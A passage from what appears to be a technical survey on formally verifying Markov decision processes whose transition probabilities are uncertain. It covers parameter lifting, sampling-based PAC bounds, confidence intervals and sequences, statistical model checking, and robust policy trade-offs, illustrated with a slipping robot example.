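Heck and colleagues implemented their method in Storm and tested it on models of communication protocols, fault-tolerant circuits and controllers with partial observations, with a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory. They first used gradient descent to find a good value, then tried to prove with their tool that no valuation in the region was better by more than a small margin, as small as 10⁻⁵. Gradient descent alone doesn't give this guarantee.

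| Test | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol model "nrp", with the big-step transformation | 100 | Proved in two seconds without splitting |
| The same protocol, without it | 5 | No result within an hour |
| One state with 23 successors, original lifting | 22 | Proved in 126 seconds |
| One state with 24 successors, original lifting | 23 | Out of memory |
| One state with up to 32 successors, generalised lifting | Up to 31 | Proved in under one second |
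| Power-management controller, generalised lifting | 16 on/off, 2 continuous | Proved in 0.62 seconds with 128 regions |
| The same controller, each on/off combination separately | 2 continuous | Proved in 699 seconds |

The original method fails on a state with many successors because it needs a separate action for every combination of parameter endpoints, and each additional parameter doubles the number of actions. On models that both versions can handle, the generalised version takes about 1.5 times as long on average because each sweep over an interval chain takes slightly longer.

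The big-step transformation never increased the number of regions, but on some circuit models with two parameters it took more time than it saved by reducing splitting. The comparison excludes models that neither variant solved within an hour, so it does not show how often both fail. Some reported proofs may also be unsound, because the tests used value iteration with a precision setting of 10⁻⁶, which does not by itself bound the error.

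### Fitting a function to samples

If the solution function is too large to compute, a tool can approximate it. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw random valuations and run a model checker on each. A linear program then finds the polynomial with the smallest maximum error on these samples. This polynomial is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, with a chosen confidence, its error stays within that maximum on all but a small fraction of the region.

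For a quadratic polynomial in two parameters, 400 samples are enough for 95% confidence that the margin holds on at least 95% of the region. In a model of a cloud service that repairs or moves failed requests, the margin was 0.040. The guarantee is statistical and applies to valuations drawn at random. A safety certificate has to cover the worst valuation, which Chi and colleagues stress may lie in the remaining 5%.

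They also search for the best or worst valuation with DIRECT, an algorithm that divides the region into boxes and evaluates the model at the centre of each. It keeps splitting boxes that are large or have promising values. The result is a proof if one knows a number L such that the probability never changes more than L times as fast as the parameters. No value in a box can then exceed the value at its centre by more than L × d, where d is the distance from the centre to the corners. On the very wet floor, L is 0.2 for the robot that drives on. One evaluation at p = 0.5 therefore shows that the failure probability is at most 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.27. This is below the limit of 0.3, so the region does not need to be split.

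A valid L is hard to find. For chains with linear transition probabilities, Chi and colleagues propose using the number of states times the largest coefficient of a parameter. This formula gives too small a value for some chains with loops. The robot that backs up has four states and coefficients of size 1, so the formula gives L = 4. But between p = 0.01 and p = 0.02, the robot's failure probability drops from 0.83 to 0.71, about twelve times as fast as p changes, because p affects every pass through the loop. A certificate that used L = 4 in this range could be false.

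In tests on 2,997 parametric models and properties, with ten minutes and 15 GB of memory for each, the sampling method completed 1,979 and the best variant of DIRECT completed 1,516. Both ran out of memory on 827. Standard DIRECT found a better value than sampling in 1,127 of the 1,339 cases that both solved, and a worse one in 59. The differences were small, averaging 0.0046 for probabilities.

Chi and colleagues also report that 86.5% of the DIRECT results lay within the sampling method's error margin. This is weak evidence, because they fitted only a constant in these tests, which makes the margin half the spread of the sampled values. They also did not compute the true optimum, so we cannot tell from these tests how close either method came to the worst case.

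### Models with infinitely many states

Solution functions and parameter lifting need a finite list of states. A robot's position on a line, for instance, can take infinitely many values. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, prove bounds for such models by finding a function V of the state and the parameters. To show that the failure probability is at most λ, V must satisfy four conditions:

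- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 at the start.
- It is at least 1/λ in every failure state.
- Its expected value does not rise from one step to the next while it is at most 1/λ.

A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average reaches 1/λ with probability at most λ. Dividing the bounds that certified the robot on the very wet floor, x(p) = 0.25 and y(p) = p, by λ = 0.3 gives such a quantity, V. It equals 0.25/0.3 in the start cell, p/0.3 in the middle cell, 1/0.3 after a fall and 0 at the dock. Because V may depend on p, it keeps the link between the two cells, which would be lost if each cell had its own copy of p.

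The tool of Mallik and Žikelić assumes that V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients and uses a solver for real arithmetic to find them. If the solver fails for a box of parameter values, the tool halves the box along its longest side and tries again. It produces a proof for every box it decides.

Their experiments use a walk along a line, where each step combines a push chosen by the policy, a constant drift and random noise. The drift and the strength of the noise are unknown. The goal is to reach position 90 with probability at least 0.9. Within a limit of 900 seconds, the faster of two solvers, MathSAT and Z3, decided at least 87.5% of the parameter range for two of the three variants, in 83 and 177 seconds. For the third variant, it decided 85% in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within the limit. These models have only one or two parameters. The choice of solver made a large difference,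 since Z3 decided less than 70% of the range on the variant that took MathSAT 177 seconds.

The tool also produces a policy as a formula, which may contain the parameters. Someone who cannot measure the drift can use such a policy only if the formula does not depend on it. In one example, with a drift between 0.25 and 0.5, the tool's policy was to always push as hard as possible, which works for the whole range.

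## Where do the intervals come from, and what does the certificate claim?

In the simplest case, an engineer supplies the uncertainty set, for instance from a manufacturer's tolerances. The certificate is then conditional on that set. If both slip probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the robot that drives on falls with probability at most 0.27. More often, the set comes from data. Engineers count how often each transition occurs, record the disturbances that act on a machine, or collect values of a parameter that changes from day to day. Suilen and colleagues add that a model may need to be sampled because it has too many states to build in full. A certificate based on samples holds only with a certain confidence.

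### From test moves to intervals

Suppose the robot makes n test moves from the same cell and slips in a fraction p̂ of them. If the moves are independent and each has the same unknown slip probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is far from p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−2nc²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an allowed error probability δ and solving for c gives

c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

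The interval from p̂ − c to p̂ + c then contains p with probability at least 1 − δ.

A certificate relies on all its intervals being correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, even if the errors are related. A verifier can therefore divide the total allowed error probability among the intervals. The robot that drives on has two unknown slip probabilities, so for 95% confidence each interval gets δ = 0.025. If the robot makes 220 test moves in each cell and slips 44 times in each, c is just under 0.1. This gives the earlier interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and the bound of 0.27 holds with 95% confidence.

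In a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval gets δ = 0.00005. With 10,000 samples of a state and action, the half-width c is about 0.023. A half-width of 0.001 takes about 5.3 million samples of every state and action, because halving the width requires four times as much data. The number of transitions matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. With 100 million transitions, 10,000 samples give a half-width of 0.033. The confidence level is also inside the logarithm, so raising it from 95% to 99.9999% in the smaller model only doubles the number of samples needed.

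### Tighter sets from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for counts of rare events varying less than counts of common ones. The Clopper-Pearson interval does, because it uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper end is the largest slip probability at which the observed number of slips or fewer would still have a chance of δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest at which the observed number or more would. For 44 slips in 220 moves, the interval runs from 0.143 to 0.268. This lowers the worst case for "drive on" from 0.27 to 0.23, so the same test moves are now enough to certify the limit of 0.25.

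The gain from using Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding is largest for rare events. If a possible transition never occurs in 10,000 samples, its upper bound in the model with 1,000 transitions is about 0.001 with Clopper-Pearson and 0.023 with Hoeffding.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, recommend Clopper-Pearson for probabilities near 0 or 1 and a corrected Wilson score interval for those near 1/2. The uncorrected Wilson interval reaches its stated confidence only on average over all values of p, so it is unsuitable for a guarantee. They also save part of the error budget by using the model's graph to find intervals they can omit. An action with one successor needs no interval, an action with two needs only one, and transitions that cannot affect the property need none. These changes reduced the number of samples in their tests by up to a factor of a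 hundred.

An L₁ ball instead limits the total absolute deviation from the observed frequencies to a radius r. For k successors, a standard choice is

r = √(2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / n).

Suppose the 1,000 transitions belong to 50 state-action pairs, each with 20 equally likely successors and 10,000 samples. The ball lets nature move about 0.03 of the probability in each distribution. Hoeffding intervals let nature raise the ten worst successors by 0.023 each, moving 0.23 in total. If only one successor is dangerous, however, the intervals are slightly tighter than the ball.

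The ball's radius grows with the number of successors. Meggendorfer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that splitting an action with many successors into a series of two-way steps reduces the number of samples needed. With two successors, the ball and the Hoeffding interval are the same set.

### What the data cannot supply

No finite sample can rule out an extremely rare transition. If a robot has circled a room a million times without leaving, its chance of leaving on each lap may be zero or one in a billion. If the chance is zero, the robot never leaves, but if it is one in a billion, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1.

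Verification therefore requires some prior knowledge of the model. The "grey box" setting provides the possible transitions, or at least the number of successors of each action. The "black box" setting provides only a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. The chance of missing a given transition in n samples is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, it takes 986 samples to bring this bound below 0.00005. Both settings also assume that the available actions are known and the system's state is observable.

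The samples for each state-action pair must be independent and come from a distribution that does not change. Suppose the 220 test moves in each cell were made in 22 batches of ten, and the floor was so uniform within each batch that all ten moves had the same outcome. The 220 moves would then be only as informative as 22 independent moves, for which the Hoeffding half-width is 0.32 instead of 0.1. The formula would still give 0.1, because it uses only the counts.

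Rarely visited states take many simulations to sample. If every simulation has to begin at the initial state and only one run in a thousand reaches a given state, collecting 10,000 samples there takes about ten million runs.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking draws conclusions about a system from simulated runs. For MDPs with unknown probabilities, the usual method simulates some runs, computes intervals, solves the resulting interval MDP, and repeats until the bounds on the value are close enough.

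Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first practical algorithm of this kind for reachability without a time limit. On one of their models, an earlier method would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update. They ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmarks, with 10,000 simulations between successive computations of the bounds. Four of the results show how much it helps to know the number of successors:

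| Model | States | Gap between bounds, successors counted | Gap, only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Zeroconf (network addresses) | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |

The gap was below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks when the number of successors was known, but below 0.1 on only six when it was not.

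A 95% interval has a 95% chance of being correct at a sample size fixed in advance. That guarantee doesn't cover repeating the computation until the bounds look good, because the data then determine when to stop. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that for the usual kinds of interval and some true probabilities, recomputing forever is certain to produce a wrong interval at some point. They found that most earlier methods use their full allowed error probability in every round, which invalidates the correctness proofs. However, Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious that they found no case where the versions based on it failed reliably in practice.

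Ashok and colleagues avoided the problem in theory by giving the first round half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on. But Kueffner and colleagues report that the original code did not distribute the confidence properly, so some gaps in the table may be too small for the intended confidence.

Confidence sequences solve the problem with fewer samples. To test the claim that the slip probability is 0.3, an observer can bet against it. The stake starts at 1, and each slip multiplies it by 4/3 while each grip multiplies it by 6/7. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1. The stake then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, by the same fact about nonnegative quantities that we used to certify models with infinitely many states. An observer who sees it reach 20 can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they have looked.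 At any moment, the confidence sequence contains all the probabilities that such bets have not yet rejected.

Kueffner and colleagues also bet against whole distributions, which avoids splitting δ among an action's successors. On a network protocol with 1,038 states, this method needed about 21,000 samples to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, while the corrected 2019 method needed about 390,000. Across all models, their approach needed about 50 times fewer samples on average. However, the required precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, and checking a limit such as 0.02 on a failure probability would take far more data.

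### From continuous motion to an interval MDP

An abstraction turns a continuous system into a finite model by dividing its state space into regions and treating each region as one state. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) applies this to systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus random noise with an unknown distribution.

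Suppose a robot moves along a line divided into half-metre regions, and one abstract action is "aim for 3.25 m". The action is available in the region from 2 m to 2.5 m only if the robot can move any distance from 0.75 m to 1.25 m, so that it can aim for 3.25 m from every position in the region. After the move, the robot is at 3.25 m plus the noise, wherever in the region it started. Its chance of ending up between 3 m and 3.5 m is therefore the chance that the noise is between −0.25 m and 0.25 m. If 9,000 of 10,000 recorded disturbances fall in that range, the Hoeffding interval in a model with 1,000 transitions runs from about 0.877 to 0.923. The same recordings can be used for every region and action, since the noise does not depend on the position.

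Badings and colleagues compute their intervals with a different technique, which Meggendorfer and colleagues prove to be a weaker version of Clopper-Pearson. Badings and colleagues used models with up to hundreds of millions of transitions, and intervals gave much more robust results than single estimates. If the bound is too low, their procedure collects more noise samples and tries again. Kueffner and colleagues list this procedure among the methods whose proofs fail because they reuse confidence, but the guarantee does hold for a sample size fixed in advance.

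With nonlinear dynamics, the chance of reaching the next region usually depends on the system's position in the current region. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*. Each interval must run from the lowest to the highest chance over all positions in the region. The verifier must also label regions cautiously, counting a region as safe only if all of it is safe.

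The bounds carry over to the original system because it corresponds to the abstraction at every step. When the system is in the region that the abstract state represents, the controller can apply an input that belongs to the chosen abstract action. The probabilities of entering each region next then form a distribution that the interval MDP allows. After the move, the system is in the region of the new abstract state, so the same argument applies to the next step. Every run of the system therefore corresponds to a run that nature could have produced, and the system cannot do worse than the robust value. The distribution may differ between visits to the same region, so nature must be allowed to choose a new one at each visit.

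Riccardi and colleagues assign a set of inputs to each abstract action, and the interval covers all of them. A second controller can then choose inputs that save energy without losing the certified bound. In their main example, a car with a known noise distribution, the intervals reflect only the choice of input and the car's unknown position within a region, so the certificate needs no confidence level.

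An abstraction built from sampled trajectories of a nonlinear system can contain transitions that nobody has observed. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* explains that a limit on how fast the dynamics vary with position can add reachable regions. The extra transitions have a lower probability bound of zero, so the model is not stable and the simpler methods for stable models do not apply.

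### Parameters drawn at random

A delivery drone faces different wind every day, and the wind affects all its moves at once. Intervals would ignore this dependence, while a worst case over all possible winds might rule out every flight. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) instead assume that the parameters are random, with an unknown distribution that can be sampled. They want to find the satisfaction probability, the chance that a randomly drawn valuation gives a model that meets the specification.

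The scenario approach replaces the infinite set of valuations with a finite sample. Suppose a model checker tests the wet-floor robot's fixed policy on 1,000 randomly drawn floors and finds a failure probability of at most 0.25 on each. If the satisfaction probability were below 1 − ν, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be below (1 − ν)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1% for ν = 0.0046. With 99% confidence, the policy therefore meets the limit on at least 99.5% of floors.

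This calculation does not depend on the number of states or parameters, because each floor contributes only a pass or a fail. Cubuktepe and colleagues also cover the case where some of the sampled models fail. In their experiments, which included a drone model with 2,500 random parameters, a few thousand samples were enough for good bounds.

The drone example concerns the probability that *some* policy completes the mission on a given day. That policy may differ from day to day, so a high probability does not mean that one policy works every day.

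The calculation also assumes that the model checker gives an exact answer for each sampled valuation. Using simulation instead introduces a further error. Chi and colleagues prove that when they fit a polynomial to simulated values, the total error margin is the sum of the simulation's margin and the fit's margin.

### Reading the certificate

A certificate might state that "with confidence 95%, the failure probability is at most 0.02". The 0.02 refers to runs of the robot, so we expect at most 20 falls in 1,000 runs. The 95% refers to the data behind the bound. If many teams collected fresh data and followed the same procedure, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a bound that holds. The confidence level doesn't limit how wrong the other bounds can be, so a team with a wrong bound may have a true failure probability of 0.03 or 0.9.

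One can add the two error probabilities only before collecting the data. At that point, the chance that a team will certify the robot at 0.02 and that its next run will then fail is at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

The confidence level is not the probability that a particular certificate is correct. If a company tests 1,000 unsafe designs and no safe ones at 95% confidence, about 50 may receive certificates, all of them wrong. A Bayesian credible interval gives the probability that the true value lies inside it, but it requires a prior distribution. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid such intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov models in general.

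The exact wording depends on where the uncertainty set came from:

| Source of the set | What a certificate for "drive on" could claim |
|---|---|
| An engineer's range | If both slip probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the failure probability is at most 0.27 |
| 220 test moves in each cell, Clopper-Pearson | With confidence 95%, the failure probability is at most 0.23 |
| 1,000 random floors, all within the limit | With confidence 99%, the failure probability is at most 0.25 on at least 99.5% of floors |

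The last claim contains three probabilities. If it is true, a run on a randomly drawn floor fails with probability at most about 0.253, which allows for the possibility that the robot always falls on the remaining 0.5% of floors.

### When the true model lies outside the set

If a true transition probability lies outside its interval, the proof no longer applies, but the bound may still hold. Suppose both slip probabilities are really 0.35. The robot then falls with probability 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23, which is below the certified 0.27 because the interval model's worst-case assumptions happen to offset the error.

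More data can remove that protection. Suppose engineers make millions of test moves with new tyres and obtain an interval from 0.199 to 0.201 for the slip probability in each cell. The certified bound on the failure probability is then about 0.161. If the tyres wear and the slip probability rises to 0.35, the true failure probability is 0.23, well above the bound. The stated confidence accounts for sampling error but not for changes in the system after the tests.

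A missing transition can cause a larger error. If a patrol robot's model contains no way to fall, its certified failure probability is zero. But a crack in the floor that trips the robot once in a million laps would make a fall certain in the long run. The worst-case analysis misses this because it considers only the transitions in the model.

Continued monitoring can reveal some of these errors. After deployment, the operator can restart the bet against a slip probability of 0.3 with a stake of 1. As long as the slip probability is 0.3 or less, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the slip probability has risen to 0.4, the stake reaches 20 after about 140 moves on average. The operator can then withdraw the certificate.

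## How much does uncertainty in the probabilities loosen the guarantee?

Wider intervals are more likely to contain the true probabilities, but they also raise the failure probability that a verifier has to certify. The same interval width may loosen the guarantee only slightly in one model but make it useless in another.

### A fixed number of steps

Suppose a robot fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.003 at each step. Its probability of failing within 100 steps is then between 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095 and 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

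| Steps | Lowest failure probability | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.260 | 0.164 |
| 500 | 0.394 | 0.777 | 0.384 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

The gap grows at first in proportion to the number of steps, then shrinks once the robot is almost certain to fail in either case.

A similar limit applies to every Markov chain. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) uses a theorem by Bian and Abate, which states that if two models never differ by more than ε in the probability of moving to any set of states, the probability of any event within k steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This follows from simulating both models together and giving them the same next state whenever possible. They separate with probability at most ε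 at each step, so they are still together after k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.002 and 100 steps, the theorem bounds the gap at 0.181, slightly more than the actual gap of 0.164. The bound is exact if one model never fails and the other fails with probability 0.002 at each step.

The theorem also limits the error from merging similar states to make a model smaller. Suppose some states have a failure probability of 0.001 and others 0.003. If the merged state copies one of them, the error per step is 0.002. Zacchia Lun and colleagues instead construct an artificial representative, which here could have a failure probability of 0.002. That halves the error per step to 0.001 and lowers the limit on the error over 100 steps from 0.181 to 0.095.

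### No time limit

Now suppose that from one state the robot fails with probability a, succeeds with probability b and otherwise tries again. Its probability f of ever failing satisfies

f = a + (1 − a − b)f, so f = a/(a + b).

If a and b both lie between 0.001 and 0.003, f can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If they lie between 0.1 and 0.102, f is between 0.495 and 0.505, although the intervals are just as wide. f depends only on the ratio of a to b, so the relative error in a and b determines how much the guarantee loosens.

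If the lower ends are zero, f ranges from 0 to 1, because the robot never fails if a = 0 and is certain to fail eventually if b = 0 and a is positive. Shrinking the intervals from [0, 0.003] to [0, 0.000001] does not narrow this range. A positive lower end does, and a Clopper-Pearson interval for b has one after a single observed success.

The same jump occurs between a robot that can never leave a room and one that leaves with a tiny probability on each lap. But over 100 steps, a transition with probability one in a billion hardly matters.

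Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved that no such jump can occur between models with the same possible transitions. If corresponding probabilities differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε, the probability of satisfying an ω-regular condition differs by at most

(1 + ε)²ⁿ − 1,

where n is the number of states. The result also holds for the optimal values of MDPs and stochastic games.

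The proof uses a formula that generalises a/(a + b). Pick one outgoing transition for every non-final state, discard any selection that contains a loop, and multiply the probabilities of the selected transitions. For the robot that backs up, with slip probability p, three selections remain:

| From the start | From the middle | Product |
|---|---|---|
| To the middle | To "fallen" | 0.05(1 − p) |
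| To the dock | To "fallen" | 0.05p |
| To the dock | To the start | 0.95p |

Only the first selection leads from the start to "fallen". Dividing its product by the sum of all three products gives 0.05(1 − p)/(0.05 + 0.95p), the same solution function as before.

The formula adds products and never subtracts them, so if every transition probability changes by at most a factor of 1 + ε, the numerator and denominator each change by at most a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ. No finite factor describes a change from zero to a positive probability. Knowing which transitions exist rules out this case, so better measurements are certain to narrow the bound. But that knowledge alone does not give a useful bound. If a and b can be any positive numbers up to 0.003, f can still be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

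The loss can grow with the number of states even when no transition can vanish. Suppose a robot starts midway between a stairwell and a dock, m cells from each, and moves one cell towards either with probability 0.5. It falls with probability 0.5. If the probability of moving towards the stairwell is known only to within 0.01 in each cell, the range is much wider:

| m | Range of the failure probability |
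|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.02 to 0.98 |

Chatterjee uses this walk to show that the growth is unavoidable. At the extremes of each range, the errors in all the cells push the robot in the same direction.

The general formula is still far too pessimistic for most purposes. For m = 10 it allows a difference of 1.34, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, and the actual difference is 0.10. Chatterjee also derives how accurate a model must be for its optimal policy to be nearly optimal in reality. With 100 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.01, every probability must be correct to within about 0.0000012 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. Computing the worst case for the model at hand is usually better.

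### Discounted reward

Discounting limits the damage because late rewards count for little. Suppose two models have the same rewards, between 0 and R, and that under a fixed policy each row of their transition matrices P and P̂ differs by at most ε in L₁ distance. One can then turn one row into the other by moving at most ε/2 of the probability. The difference between the value functions V and V̂ is

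V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

Let D be the largest difference in any state. The last term is at most γD. All values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so moving ε/2 of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by at most εR/(2(1 − γ)). This gives

D ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, so D ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)²).

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this result the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

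Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case. The usual proof lets another ε/2 of the probability go astray at every step, even when the total already exceeds one. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most R(1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ). Adding up the discounted differences gives

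D ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The exact worst case occurs with two models that share the same two states. The agent earns 1 at every step in the first state and 0 in the second. In one model it stays in the first state forever, and in the other it moves to the second with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns. Lobel and Parr also give a version of the bound for a fixed number of steps. Over 100 steps without discounting, ε = 0.01 can reduce the expected total reward by at most 21.2 out of 100.

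Most systems can recover from a bad step, and both bounds are then too high. Suppose a machine earns 1 when it works and 0 when it does not, and that it works at the next step with probability 0.9 whatever its present state. If the true probability is 0.895, the L₁ distance is again 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the value drops by only 0.495, a hundredth of what the simulation lemma allows. The reason is that the two states' values differ by only 1, not by 100. Using the actual spread of V in the proof gives the better bound

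D ≤ γε(max V − min V)/(2(1 − γ)),

which is exactly 0.495 here.

These bounds apply to a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr note that a policy optimised on the estimated model can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice the bound. This is because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

### Which probability to measure next

When a bound is too loose, data on some transitions will tighten it much more than data on others. For the robot that keeps trying, the worst case is a = 0.003 and b = 0.001, with f = 0.75. Lowering the upper end for a by 0.0001 reduces the bound by about 0.006. Raising the lower end for b by the same amount reduces it by about 0.018, so it is more useful to measure the probability of success more precisely.

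Sensitivity analysis finds such differences with derivatives. The derivative with respect to a transition probability is the expected number of visits to the state times the difference in value between the successor that gains probability and the one that loses it. In the worst case, the robot makes 1/(a + b) = 250 attempts on average. Moving probability from "try again", with value 0.75, to "success", with value 0, lowers f at a rate of 250 × 0.75 = 187.5. Moving it from "failure", with value 1, to "try again" lowers f at a rate of 250 × 0.25 = 62.5.

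Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, apply the idea to interval models and other sets described by linear inequalities. The parameters can be the numbers of samples, which determine the widths of the intervals. In their example, a vehicle delivers a package in an area with five types of terrain, each with its own slip probability. Its expected travel time is 25.5 steps under the estimated slip probabilities and 21.6 under the true ones. Three of the terrains show why a large effect on travel time is not enough reason to sample:

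| Terrain | Samples so far | Effect of the slip probability on the estimated time | Effect of one more sample on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |

Terrain 4 has the largest effect on travel time, but the engineers already know its slip probability fairly well. Another sample from terrain 1 should lower the bound about 40 times as much as another from terrain 4. The vehicle never crosses terrain 3, so samples from there would not lower it.

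The method first solves the dual linear program for the robust value. The solution shows which limits on the probabilities are binding in the worst case, and these limits form a system of linear equations. Differentiating that system gives one linear system per parameter. To find only the k largest derivatives, Badings and colleagues solve a single linear program. It gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k, and maximises the weighted sum of the derivatives, so the k largest each get a weight of 1. The derivative may not exist if more than one choice of probabilities gives the worst case, and the method requires that no transition's probability can fall to zero.

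They tested it on grid worlds, with a limit of one hour for verification:

| Model | States | Parameters | Computing the value | All derivatives | Largest derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 s | 613 s | 49 s |
| Exact probabilities | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | 37,078 s (extrapolated) | 1,550 s |
| Intervals | 5,000 | 921 | 30 s | 25 s | 0.9 s |
| Intervals | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 s | 160 s | 3.5 s |
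| Intervals | 80,000 | 100 | Timed out | – | – |

With intervals, finding the most useful parameter took about 3% of the verification time for the model with 5,000 states and about 1% for the model with 20,000. The bottleneck is solving the linear program for the robust value, and robust value iteration could replace that step. For parametric chains too large to store, the simulated runs of Gall and colleagues can approximate the derivatives.

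Badings and colleagues also used the derivatives to decide where to sample. They started with 100 samples per parameter in a grid world with 100 terrain types and in a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Each round, they collected more samples for one parameter, 25 in the grid world or 250 in the drone model. Choosing the parameter with the largest derivative brought the upper bound down towards the true value faster than sampling uniformly, choosing the widest interval, or weighting each interval's width by the expected number of visits. But the 90% confidence applied to each interval separately, so the resulting bounds were not guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence overall. Such a guarantee would also have to account for the repeated use of the data, for example with confidence sequences.

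### What a robust policy gives up

A designer can use the uncertainty set to choose a policy as well as to check one. The resulting robust policy may do worse than another policy if the nominal (estimated) probabilities are correct. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls this loss the "price of robustness", a term from Bertsimas and Sim.

Suppose the best guess for the robot's slip probability is 0.25 in both cells, while the allowed range is still 0.1 to 0.3:

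| Policy in the middle cell | Failure probability at the best guess | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.188 | 0.270 |
| Drive on with probability 0.3, otherwise back up | 0.165 | 0.280 |
| Back up | 0.130 | 0.310 |

Choosing the robust policy, "drive on", loses 0.057 at the best guess and gains 0.040 in the worst case. If the best guess were 0.2, this choice would lose nothing, because "drive on" would also be the best policy at that value. A designer who only needs a guarantee of 0.29 can choose the randomised policy, which fails less often than "drive on" on the floor that seems most likely.

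The loss in nominal performance from using a robust policy also varies widely across experiments. In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), robust policies had far lower worst-case costs than nominal ones and barely higher costs under the nominal distribution. The test problems were small, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and only two time steps, so the result may not carry over to long runs in finite MDPs.

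*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) found a clearer trade-off in a version of the gambler's problem, in which a player bets on repeated coin flips. The experiment varied the size of the uncertainty set and the actual probability of winning a flip, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Larger sets helped when that probability was at most 0.6 but could reduce performance when it was higher. A medium-sized set did reasonably well in both cases.

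The nominal policy can perform very poorly in the worst case. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compared policies by their long-run average reward in three models. In the worst case, the nominal policies averaged −2, −1 and 0.1, while the robust ones averaged 0, −0.075 and 0.4. The nominal policies relied on favourable outcomes that the worst-case probabilities made less likely.

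In some applications, robustness only shifts a threshold. Grand-Clément and Goyal (2020), in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, studied when hospitals should move deteriorating patients to intensive care before an emergency. Under fairly general assumptions, the robust policy still transfers patients above a certain level of risk, but that level is lower than under the nominal policy. Doctors can follow this rule as easily as the nominal one, though it fills intensive care beds sooner.

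### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Many researchers object that real environments are not adversarial. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

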